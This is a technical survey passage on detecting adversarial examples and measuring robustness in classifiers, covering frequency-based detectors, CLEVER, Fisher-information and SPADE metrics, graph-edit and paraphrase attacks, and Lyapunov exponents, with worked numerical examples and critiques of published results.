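### Reading the network's feature maps

Harder and colleagues built a detector for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks that applies the Fourier transform to feature maps from several layers of a convolutional network. Feature maps are grids of numbers that record where each layer found particular patterns in the image. The detector passes the magnitudes or phases of the transformed maps to a classifier.

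Two established detectors served as comparisons. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the data spread in around it. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a model's internal values for an input lie from the average for the closest class, allowing for how much those values normally vary.

| Detector (AUROC) | BIM, CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-10 | BIM, CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner, CIFAR-100 |
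|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.933 | 0.853 | 0.850 | 0.672 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.846 | 0.813 | 0.947 |
| Input magnitudes | 0.978 | 0.561 | 0.941 | 0.546 |
| Feature-map magnitudes | 1.000 | 0.777 | 0.995 | 0.930 |
| Feature-map phases | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.840 |

Phases gave the best result for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, but the Mahalanobis distance did better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

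DeepFool became easier to detect deeper in the network, where the AUROC from magnitudes rose from 0.621 in the earliest layers to 0.948 in the last. A successful attack has to change the output, so it must also affect some layer before the output, however small the change to the input. A detector that uses late layers therefore responds more to the attack's effect than to the size of the input change.

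Some of these detectors failed badly on attacks they were not trained on. The Mahalanobis detector trained on BIM had an AUROC of 0.200 on FGSM, so it usually gave clean images higher suspicion scores than attacked ones. The detector based on feature-map magnitudes, trained on Carlini-Wagner, scored 0.331 on DeepFool. The phase-based detector did better, scoring about 0.90 when trained on either of those two attacks and tested on the other. Harder and colleagues left open how any of their detectors would perform against an attacker who knows about them.

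### The small singular values of an image

A detector that needs examples of each attack is of limited use when the attack is unknown. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) proposes a test that needs only clean images.

The test treats an image as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and splits it into simple patterns:

X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern multiplies one vertical profile, u, by one horizontal profile, v. The singular values s₁, s₂ and so on give the patterns' weights, from largest to smallest. A few large singular values account for most of a typical clean image. A perturbation can change any singular value by only a limited amount, but that amount may be large compared with the smallest ones. The test has three steps:

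1. Find the first position m from which the singular values are at most 1% of the largest one in 95% of clean training images.
2. Compute ρ = sₘ² + sₘ₊₁² + … for every training image, and record the 5th and 95th percentiles.
3. Flag any new image whose ρ lies outside that range.

The test has a 10% false-alarm rate by design. Kumar tried it on FGSM, PGD and FGSM with momentum. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it detected every attacked image at perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it detected 90% at the two smallest budgets, 0.01 and 0.03, but only 78% to 81% at 0.3. That drop is odd, since a larger perturbation should disturb the small singular values more.

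The test misses tiny perturbations because ρ adds up squared singular values. A 2-by-2 image with every pixel at 0.5 has singular values of 1 and 0. Adding and subtracting ε in a checkerboard pattern raises the second singular value to 2ε. Its square is then 4ε², which is 0.04 for ε = 0.1 but 0.00000004 for ε = 0.0001. Kumar's test could not detect FGSM at ε = 0.0001.

Kumar describes the change in ρ as order ε². If the clean image's small singular values are not zero, ρ can also change in proportion to ε, but a tiny perturbation still has little effect. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 0.0001 can shift √ρ by at most 0.0055, while the clean range is about 0.006 to 0.089.

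An ordinary 8-bit image file couldn't store a change of 0.0001. A more serious gap is that Kumar did not test DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, the attacks that were hardest to see in the Fourier magnitudes.

### Principal components and the blank borders of MNIST

Principal component analysis ranks the directions in which a set of images varies, from most to least variation, and gives each image one coefficient per direction. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) divided each coefficient by its typical size in the training data and measured how widely the lowest-ranked coefficients varied within each image. They varied much more in attacked images than in clean ones. The detection AUROC was 1.00 for FGSM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For an iterative attack, it was 1.00 on MNIST, 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.924 on Tiny ImageNet.

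The MNIST result was suspiciously strong, with every FGSM image more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the difference on MNIST with their own attack and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero because the digits sit in the middle of the picture. The lowest-ranked components consist mainly of those pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Typical attacks brighten the border slightly, and even that small change is enormous relative to the normal variation in these components.

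On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. Hendrycks and Gimpel got their good result on that data set with an attack that does not search for the smallest perturbation, so both findings can be right. Harder and colleagues later found the same difference between the two kinds of attack in the Fourier magnitudes.

The MNIST signature was also easy to avoid. Carlini and Wagner produced successful attacks that changed only the high-ranked components. Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to make attacked images with normal variation, but because of their search method they failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried.

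The blank borders probably also helped Kumar's test. Rows of zeros make some singular values zero, and the lower limit for ρ on MNIST was about 10⁻¹⁵. Perfect detection on MNIST is therefore weak evidence for a singular-value signature in ordinary photographs.

### Whether perturbations are high-frequency

Many detectors assume that adversarial perturbations are fine, high-frequency noise. *FeatureLens* (2025), a detector that uses 51 image features, assumes that perturbations tend to amplify high frequencies. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, assume roughly the opposite. Their detector looks for images that carry hidden instructions for a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. One of its two frequency features is the ratio

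energy at high frequencies / energy at low frequencies,

which they expect attacks to lower.

In the four-pixel image, an attack can raise or lower the ratio of high to low frequencies. If only the constant term counts as low-frequency, the clean ratio is 0.75/3.61 = 0.21. The alternating change raises it to 0.41, and the same change with reversed signs lowers it to 0.10. The constant change lowers it to 0.14 but leaves the high frequencies unchanged.

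*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) traces the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency to two observations. People can't see the perturbations, which suggested fine detail, and early defences that blurred or compressed images had some success. Most of those experiments used CIFAR-10, and the defences worked less well on larger data sets. Researchers can't easily run the opposite test, because removing low frequencies also removes much of what a model needs to recognise the object.

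Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected the output, and ran attacks restricted to one frequency at a time. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, high frequencies had the most influence, and high-frequency attacks succeeded more often. After adversarial training, low-frequency attacks worked better. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, the most influential frequencies were low to medium even before adversarial training.

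The researchers also trained models on images with parts of the spectrum missing. Removing 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. They concluded that the frequency of a perturbation depends on the data set.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reports a more uniform pattern across ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It used wavelets, short waves that cover only part of an image, and found that clean and attacked images differed most in the upper part of the low-frequency range. It compared clean and attacked content within each band, so a band with little clean content could show a large difference even if it held little of the perturbation's energy. No choice of wavelet completely separated the perturbation from the image.

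The direction of a signature can reverse between similar attacks. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) studies attacks hidden in super-resolution models, which produce sharper, larger versions of images. The altered model adds a perturbation as it enlarges the image, which can make a separate classifier label a war plane as a trailer truck. The paper's detector averages the energy at each distance from the centre of the spectrum, giving 256 numbers per image. The table compares this detector with the magnitude detector from SpectralDefense.

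| Super-resolution model | New detector, trained on this model | New detector, trained on the other two | SpectralDefense magnitudes, trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 0.926 | 0.564 | 0.649 |
| EDSR | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.788 |
| SwinIR | 0.997 | 0.936 | 0.844 |

The attacks on EDSR and SwinIR sharply raised the energy at the highest frequencies, while the attack on SRCNN mostly lowered it. The detector trained on the first two attacks therefore labelled every attacked SRCNN image as clean. Training on all three fixed the problem, but an operator facing an unknown attack wouldn't have examples of it to train on.

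### Perturbations mirror the model they attack

The data set is only part of the explanation. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that perturbations also depend on the frequencies that a model relies on, and were more concentrated at low frequencies when the model favoured those. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, turned this idea into a measure with three steps:

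1. Compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to every pixel.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the gradient. They prove that this gives the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients.
3. Add up the energy in each frequency band and divide by the total, leaving out the constant term.

The result, averaged over many images, is the model's Fourier sensitivity. An attack that follows the gradient should produce a perturbation with a similar spectrum. For a linear model, the gradient of the score is the list of weights, and the most damaging perturbation with a fixed L2 length is proportional to those weights. If the weights are (4, −1, −2, −1), both the weights and the perturbation have 82% of their energy at one cycle and 18% at two.

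An L∞ attack uses only the signs, (1, −1, −1, −1), or their negatives. Either pattern has 25% of its energy at the constant term, 50% at one cycle and 25% at two. Taking signs therefore makes the match less exact, and Maiya and colleagues also note that it moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies.

Krishnamachari and colleagues found that ordinary CIFAR-10 models were most sensitive to high frequencies, models trained on house-number photographs to low ones, and ImageNet models to a wide range with a peak in the middle. Adversarial training shifted the sensitivity to low frequencies in every case. Network design also mattered, since on ImageNet InceptionV3 was sensitive to lower frequencies than a vision transformer was.

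The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed the model but kept the data the same. A penalty during training pushed the model's sensitivity towards a chosen frequency band. When the model was trained to favour middle frequencies, attacks on it produced perturbations concentrated in those frequencies.

This explains much of the disagreement, at least for attacks that follow the gradient. It also limits the value of a signature, because an operator may learn more about the model than about the attacker from a perturbation's frequencies. An operator who has the model could have computed its sensitivity without seeing any attack.

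### Low-frequency attacks and frequency reliance

An attacker can also choose which frequencies to perturb. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) changes images through the compressed representation that an image generator uses, which favours smooth changes. Across 100 images, its perturbations were more concentrated at low frequencies than those of any other attack in the comparison. With three different substitute models, its average success rates over nine classifiers, including the substitute itself, were 89.9%, 92.4% and 98.4%. A detector that checks only for extra high-frequency energy could miss such an attack.

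The low-frequency attack's perturbations typically exceeded their nominal L∞ limit of 16/255, which was possible because the attack only penalised violations instead of forbidding them. The average PSNR with the first substitute model was 22.26 decibels, while any perturbation within the limit would have a PSNR of at least 24.05.

The frequencies that a model relies on might indicate how vulnerable it is. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks trained to imitate activity in seven regions of the human visual cortex, along with control networks. The paper estimated each network's reliance on a frequency band from the share of perturbation energy in that band. Reliance on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies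 below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the band from 56 to 112 cycles.

The researchers then trained new networks to rely on particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside the chosen band, which destroyed the shapes there but left the band intact. The networks shifted towards the intended frequencies. But relying more on the 28-to-56-cycle band made them less robust, and a stronger shift reduced robustness further. A low-frequency bias helped only modestly, even though it changed the networks' reliance far more than imitating the brain had. Combining the two biases also left the networks less robust than ordinary ones.

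Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust. A frequency measure could rank those networks almost perfectly and still give the wrong answer for a network trained differently.

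## Sensitivity of the model at an input

A perturbation's frequencies depend partly on the model it targets, so an operator may learn more by studying the model directly. Sensitivity measures estimate the largest change in the output that a small change to the input could cause. They do not require an example of an attack, so they are useful when the attacker is unknown. However, most of them rely on the model's gradients, which can be misleading.

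### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

The Jacobian J of a model at an input x has one row per output and one column per input number. A small perturbation δ changes the output f(x) by about Jδ. The largest singular value of J, written σ, is the greatest factor by which J can stretch a vector, so in L2 lengths

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≈ ‖Jδ‖ ≤ σ‖δ‖.

Suppose a model has two outputs, 3a + 4b and 0.4a − 0.3b. Its Jacobian has singular values 5 and 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.2 along (0.6, 0.8) changes the output by 1, while one of the same length along (0.8, −0.6) changes it by 0.1.

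In a deep network, J is the product of the layers' Jacobians. Its largest singular value therefore measures the most a small perturbation can grow between input and output, while dynamical measures follow that growth layer by layer.

The bound is exact for a linear model but only approximate for others, whose Jacobian varies from point to point. The Lipschitz constant over a region is the smallest L for which ‖f(y) − f(z)‖ ≤ L‖y − z‖ for all points y and z in the region. For a differentiable model and a ball around x, L is the largest σ in the ball. For example, the slope of f(x) = x² is 2 at x = 1 and reaches 3 within 0.5 of that point. Moving x from 1 to 1.5 raises f by 1.25, which is more than the first-order estimate of 1 but within the Lipschitz bound of 1.5.

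### CLEVER and the distance to the boundary

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, build on a score that they had introduced earlier that year, which converts a Lipschitz constant into a perturbation size. Let g(x) be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of some other class t. The label can't change to t while g is positive, and

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of g within a radius R of x. No perturbation shorter than g(x)/L can therefore make t overtake the predicted class, provided it stays within that radius. The CLEVER score is the smaller of g(x)/L and R.

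For the linear model that computes 3a + 4b, the clean input (0.252, 0.036) has g = 0.9 and L = 5. The score is 0.9/5 = 0.18, which is the exact distance to the boundary. For L∞ perturbations, L is the largest sum of absolute gradient entries, here 3 + 4 = 7, and the score is 0.9/7 ≈ 0.129.

CLEVER estimates L by sampling because nobody can check every point in the ball around a real image. It computes the gradient of g at random points in the ball, keeps the largest gradient length from each batch, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has an upper limit, and the fitted limit is the estimate of L. For an ImageNet model, Weng and colleagues used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or 204,800 gradients for each image and target class.

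They compared the average score with the average L2 size of the perturbations that the Carlini-Wagner attack found.

| Network | Target class | CLEVER score | Carlini-Wagner size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, CIFAR-10 | second most likely | 0.024 | 0.101 |
| Seven-layer network, CIFAR-10 | least likely | 0.057 | 0.310 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | second most likely | 0.142 | 0.206 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | least likely | 0.447 | 0.661 |

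The smallest successful perturbation is no larger than the one an attack finds and, if the estimate of L is right, at least as large as the score. The averages fit this order, but they don't show that the scores are valid lower bounds, because the true minimum is unknown.

### Masked gradients

A sampled maximum can miss the true maximum. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that the resulting error can be severe. Gradient masking is anything that makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, whether or not the designer intended it.

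Goodfellow's example puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network, rounding each input number to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly changes the image, so the network stays about as vulnerable as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at almost every random point. CLEVER therefore treats the model as constant and gives it an excellent score.

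A staircase has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps, and one could object that CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces the jumps with very steep ramps. Suppose a model has a single input and the ramps cover one millionth of its range. The chance that at least one of 204,800 random points lands on a ramp is about 18%. If one did, it would cause the opposite error, because the slope there is a million times the usual one and the score would drop almost to zero.

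Rounding inside a computer can flatten gradients too. Goodfellow also points out that a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their model processes its input. Such a designer can skip the staircase and take the network's gradient at the rounded input. They tested this on DenseNet-121 with two transformations that mask gradients: JPEG compression and a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour. The scores fell by 19% to 28%, so masking no longer inflated them. CLEVER also uses logits instead of softmax outputs, which avoids the flat gradients of very confident predictions.

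The reply solves the problem for a layer that the evaluator knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It does not reveal masking that nobody has noticed.

A later result suggests the worry was justified. In *SPADE*, Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2021) computed CLEVER scores for two versions of a small MNIST network. On 100 random digits, the undefended version averaged 68.5 and the adversarially trained version 0.43, the reverse of the expected order. If these are L2 distances between images with pixel values from 0 to 1, as they appear to be, 68.5 is impossible, since no two images of 28 by 28 pixels are more than 28 apart. On ten digits that their own method picked as especially vulnerable, the undefended version averaged 0.049 and the trained version 0.112, as expected. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to the choice of images. A few digits with almost no gradient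 would be enough to inflate the average.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it directly, without designing a special attack for each suspect model. An evaluator could use this measurement to decide whether to trust a gradient-based score.

### The Fisher-information metric

The Jacobian of the logits ignores how confident the model is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose a metric that takes confidence into account. Let pₖ be the softmax output for class k, and qₖ the gradient of ln pₖ with respect to the input. The Fisher information matrix is

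F(x) = Σ pₖ qₖqₖᵀ, summed over all classes.

It approximates how far a small perturbation moves the output probabilities:

KL(p, p′) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/p′ₖ), with p and p′ the probabilities before and after the change. The largest eigenvalue of F, which the paper calls its spectral norm and writes ‖F‖, gives the worst case for perturbations of a fixed L2 length. The derivation assumes a softmax output and a perturbation so small that third-order terms don't matter.

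The Fisher norm is related to the Jacobian of the logits by

‖F‖ ≤ 2 × max pₖ(1 − pₖ) × σ².

This is the version in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text lacks the factor 2, which the two-class case requires.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, F has about 22.7 billion entries. Power iteration finds its largest eigenvalue without building the matrix:

1. Compute qₖ for every class and store these gradients as the columns of a matrix Q, with the probabilities on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. Then F = QΛQᵀ.
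2. Start with the gradient for the most likely class, scaled to length 1, as the vector b.
3. Compute Fb from right to left, as Q(Λ(Qᵀb)).
4. Record bᵀFb as the current estimate, then scale Fb to length 1 and use it as the new b.
5. Stop when the estimate barely changes.

If F were a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and b started halfway between the two axes, the estimates would be 2.5, 3.82 and 3.99, approaching the correct value of 4.

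Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between their metric and vulnerability to attacks. They use 500 CIFAR-10 images to compare four networks, all adversarially trained with the Carlini-Wagner attack. They average both ‖F‖, which should be low for a robust model, and 1/‖F‖, which should be high.

| Network | Average ‖F‖ | Average 1/‖F‖ | Carlini-Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
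| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

The average of 1/‖F‖ ranks the four networks in the same order as the Carlini-Wagner success rate, which a random ranking would do one time in 24. The average of ‖F‖ swaps ResNet18 and ViT-B-16, so which of the two is rated more robust depends on the version of the metric. Neither version matches the order for PGD, which the researchers set aside because they had trained the networks against a different attack. The correlations they report, from 0.80 to 0.95, are between the metric and a Lipschitz-based measure, not attack success.

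Other results also suggest caution. Adversarial training of ResNet18 lowered the average ‖F‖ by 66% and the success of Carlini-Wagner, the attack used in training, by 68%. It lowered the success of PGD by only 13%, so one number for the model can't track both attacks. The average ‖F‖ can also be higher on a data set where an attack succeeds less often. For ResNet18 it was 5.95 on chest X-rays and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, but Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 37% of the X-rays and 62% of the CIFAR-100 images.

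Zhang and colleagues also estimate the metric without gradients, using the model's outputs at slightly shifted inputs. For ResNet18, this gave 0.0056 instead of 5.95 on the X-rays and 0.0032 instead of 0.73 on CIFAR-100. The two datasets kept their order, but the values were hundreds of times too small because random shifts rarely point in the worst direction. With gradients, computing the metric for ResNet18 took nearly three times as long as running the Carlini-Wagner attack.

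### A confident model that is no more robust

The paper interprets a small Fisher norm at a confident prediction as a sign that the region is stable. A two-class model shows why that can be wrong. Let the score be z = 3a + 4b and the probability of "yes" be p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Fisher norm is then p(1 − p) times the squared length of the weights.

At the input (0.551, 0.735), the score is 4.6 and the probability is 0.99. The Fisher norm is 0.99 × 0.01 × 25 ≈ 0.25, and the boundary is 4.6/5 = 0.92 away. The table shows what happens at the same input when all the weights shrink or grow by a factor of 10.

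| Weights | Probability of "yes" | Lipschitz constant of the score | Fisher norm | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| (3, 4) | 0.99 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| (30, 40) | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 50 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.92 |

All three models label each input identically, so an attacker needs the same perturbation against each of them. But multiplying the weights (3, 4) by 10 shrinks the Fisher norm almost to zero, which would suggest near-perfect robustness, while the tenfold increase in the Lipschitz constant would suggest lower robustness. CLEVER's ratio, g(x)/L, is 0.92 in every row because the score and its Lipschitz constant grow by the same factor.

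The Fisher norm fails here because it approximates the KL divergence well only for very small steps. For the model with weights (3, 4), moving the input to the boundary changes the probability from 0.99 to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.64, but the approximation ½ δᵀFδ gives 0.10. For the model with weights (30, 40), the KL divergence is 0.69 and the approximation gives about 10⁻¹⁷.

An average of 1/‖F‖ is especially exposed to this problem, since a single very confident prediction can dominate it. Zhang and colleagues treat MNIST as an outlier for a related reason. ResNet18's predictions on MNIST were so confident that the average of 1/‖F‖ reached 24,511, with many extreme values. Attacks on that network rarely succeeded, so confidence and robustness can occur together, but the metric can't be used to distinguish that case from a mere rescaling of the weights.

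### SPADE and distances between real inputs

Cheng and colleagues designed SPADE to work without gradients or access to the model's parameters. It needs only a set of inputs and the model's outputs for them, and looks for inputs that are close together but have outputs far apart. The method has three steps:

1. Link each input to its k nearest neighbours to form one graph, and do the same for the outputs to form another.
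2. Write each graph as a Laplacian matrix. For any assignment of numbers v to the points, vᵀLv is the sum of the squared differences across the graph's links.
3. Find the assignment that maximises vᵀL_Xv / vᵀL_Yv, where L_X belongs to the input graph and L_Y to the output graph. The maximum is the SPADE score, and it is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the two matrices.

The paper treats every link as a one-unit electrical resistor and measures the distance between two points as the resistance between them. If a single path joins the points, this resistance distance equals the number of links in the path. Additional paths shorten it.

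Suppose the input graph links three images in the order A–B–C and the output graph links them in the order A–C–B. A and B are one link apart in the input graph and two links apart in the output graph, so the model stretches their distance by a factor of 2, the largest stretch of any pair. The SPADE score is (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.62. Cheng and colleagues prove that the score is always at least as large as both the largest stretch and the model's smallest Lipschitz constant under these distances.

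For models adversarially trained with increasing perturbation sizes, every score the method gave was in the correct order. With ten neighbours per image, the score fell from 42 to 40, 37 and 33 on MNIST, and from 432 to 256, 200, 171 and 79 on CIFAR-10. The method gave no score for the two most strongly trained CIFAR-10 models because their output graphs split into separate pieces.

Scores aren't directly comparable across datasets or neighbour counts. The undefended MNIST model scored 42, lower than the best-defended CIFAR-10 model at 79, and using 20 neighbours instead of ten lowered the undefended CIFAR-10 score from 432 to 344. On MNIST, the 100 pairs of images that SPADE picked as most stretched became more stretched overall as training strengthened, from an average factor of 6.6 to 7.7, even though the model's score fell.

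SPADE can also score individual images. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on MNIST, using larger perturbations for the images with the highest scores. The model correctly classified 88.5% of strongly attacked images, compared with 83.1% for a model trained with randomly assigned perturbation sizes. The scores therefore help identify which images need more protection.

But the score depends on distances between existing images, and an attacked image is usually much closer to its original than any other image is. A model could give similar outputs for neighbouring images while its output still changes sharply at points between them.

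### Edits to a graph

Some models take a graph as their input, such as a bank's record of who lends to whom. Many of these models share an operation in which each node combines its own value with those of its neighbours. An attacker can add or delete links without seeing the model or its outputs. *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) defines the strength of such an edit by how much it changes this shared operation.

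Let A be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and for each node with itself, and let D hold the row sums of A on its diagonal. The shared operation, called a graph filter, is

S = D^(−α) A D^(α−1),

where α, between 0 and 1, depends on the model. The strength of an edit that turns S into S′ is the square root of the summed squared entries of S′ᵏ − Sᵏ, where k is the number of links over which information travels. As the attacker doesn't know α, the paper replaces this with a lower bound that doesn't depend on it:

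| √(Σ λ′ᵢ²ᵏ) − √(Σ λᵢ²ᵏ) |,

where λᵢ and λ′ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the filter before and after the edit.

The table applies both formulas to three nodes linked in the order A–B–C, with k = 1 and α = ½.

| Edit | Eigenvalues afterwards | Spectral lower bound | Change in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1/2, −1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| delete B–C | 1, 1, 0 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| add A–C | 1, 0, 0 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
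| replace A–B with A–C | 1, 1/2, −1/6 | 0 | 0.85 |

The last edit changes the filter most but does not change the eigenvalues, because the new graph is the old one with B and C swapped. The spectral measure therefore can't detect a change in who is linked to whom if the graph keeps the same shape, and such a change could matter a great deal in fraud detection.

Xu and colleagues tested edits selected by this measure on three kinds of model. On Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers that cite one another, the average F1 score over the classes fell by 5.3 points for a graph convolutional network, 7.1 for label propagation and 8.3 for Node2vec. Random edits lowered the same scores by 2.0, 4.1 and 6.4 points. Node2vec, which lost the most on Cora-ML, lost the least of the three on a network of political blogs. The spectral change does not take the model into account, so it misses much of what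 determines an edit's effect.

### Paraphrases and a second opinion on meaning

The length of a perturbation means little for text, because replacing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) measures a paraphrase with two models that turn text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The target is the model under attack, and the reference is a separate model that stands in for a judge of meaning. A paraphrase is dangerous if it barely moves the reference embedding but moves the target embedding a long way.

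They treat small rewordings of a sentence as a continuous vector u, with Jacobians J_M for the target and J_P for the reference. The local attackability index is

λ* = max uᵀAu / uᵀBu, where A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_PᵀJ_P.

The top generalised eigenvalue, λ*, is the largest λ for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution u. If the reference embedding may move by at most η, the target embedding can move by up to about η√λ*.

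Suppose one kind of rewording moves both the target and reference embeddings by 3 units, and another moves the target by 2 and the reference by 0.5, each in its own direction. The largest singular value of J_M is 3, which corresponds to the first kind. But the second kind moves the target four times as far as the reference, so λ* = 16. With η = 0.1, the target embedding can move by 0.4.

That movement may not change the label, since the classifier might depend only on the direction that the first kind of rewording affects. In that case, the embedding could move only 0.1 towards the boundary. The paper therefore defines a second quantity, Σ, which measures only movement towards the boundary and never exceeds λ*. In the linear approximation, a paraphrase can change the label if η√Σ is greater than the embedding's distance from the boundary.

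Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari computed both quantities for FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, on 190 sentences it had classified correctly. The median ratio of λ* to Σ was about 110 for artificial blends of words and about 30 for real paraphrases. In terms of distance, λ* typically overstated the possible movement towards the boundary by a factor of about 11 for the blends and about 5 for the paraphrases.

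At the largest budget, the linear approximation predicted that paraphrases could change the label of about 97% of the sentences. A search through all the generated paraphrases, typically 35 per sentence, found one that changed the label for only about 39%. The search may have missed some successful paraphrases, and the researchers note that the approximation also overestimates how many labels can be changed.

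Part of that error probably arises because the index describes much smaller changes than an actual rewording makes. In the test on blends of words, the approximation was close up to η ≈ 0.03, but every real paraphrase moved the reference embedding by at least about 0.25.

### Sensitivity at an input that has already arrived

Sensitivity measures can bound or rank the harm that perturbations could do, but they don't show how strong a particular attack was. Without the clean original, an operator who has the model knows σ but not ‖δ‖, and so can't compute the bound σ‖δ‖.

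Even knowing the size of the perturbation would not be enough to determine the strength of the attack, since changes of equal size can have different effects. On the model 3a + 4b, the input (0.132, −0.124) has a sensitivity of 5 and is 0.02 away from the boundary, whether it is genuine or attacked.

A stronger attack can even make an input look safer by lowering its Fisher norm. Suppose an attacker starts from the clean input with a score of 0.9 and stops just past the boundary, at −0.1. With probabilities computed as in the two-class example, the Fisher norm at the attacked input is 6.2. If the attacker continues to a score of −4.6, the effect is more than five times as large and the model assigns 99% probability to the wrong class, but the Fisher norm falls to 0.25.

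## Lyapunov exponents and other dynamical measures

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a small disturbance grows or shrinks in a system that changes step by step. Physicists use it to recognise chaos, in which a tiny difference between two starting points soon becomes a large one. Adversarial examples look similar, because a tiny change to the input greatly changes the output. Several researchers have used Lyapunov exponents to detect attacks or rate models, but they have given the name to quantities that measure different things.

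### The exponent on the doubling map

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) illustrates the Lyapunov exponent with the doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part of the result. The table tracks two nearby starting points. The gap between them is the shorter distance around a circle on which 0 and 1 are the same point, so it can never exceed 0.5.

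| Step | From 0.37 | From 0.38 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The exponent after t steps is

λ = (1/t) × ln(gap after t steps / starting gap).

After five steps the exponent is ln(32)/5 = 0.693, which equals ln 2 because the gap doubles at each step. A map that halved every number would have an exponent of −0.693.

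At the sixth step the gap is too close to its maximum size to double again, so the estimate drops to 0.597. The strict definition avoids this by using an infinitely small gap and infinitely many steps. In practice, researchers start with a small gap, record how much it grows in one step, and shrink it back to its original size before the next. On the doubling map this gives 0.693 however many steps they take. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) applies the procedure to neural networks, using layers in place of time steps and small perturbations that no attacker has chosen.

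Three quantities in research on adversarial attacks go by the name of Lyapunov exponent.

| Quantity | What plays the part of time | What someone needs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-series exponent | position in the image | one image |
| Hidden-state growth rate | depth in the network | the clean and the attacked input, and the model |
| Finite-time exponent | depth in the network | one input and the model |

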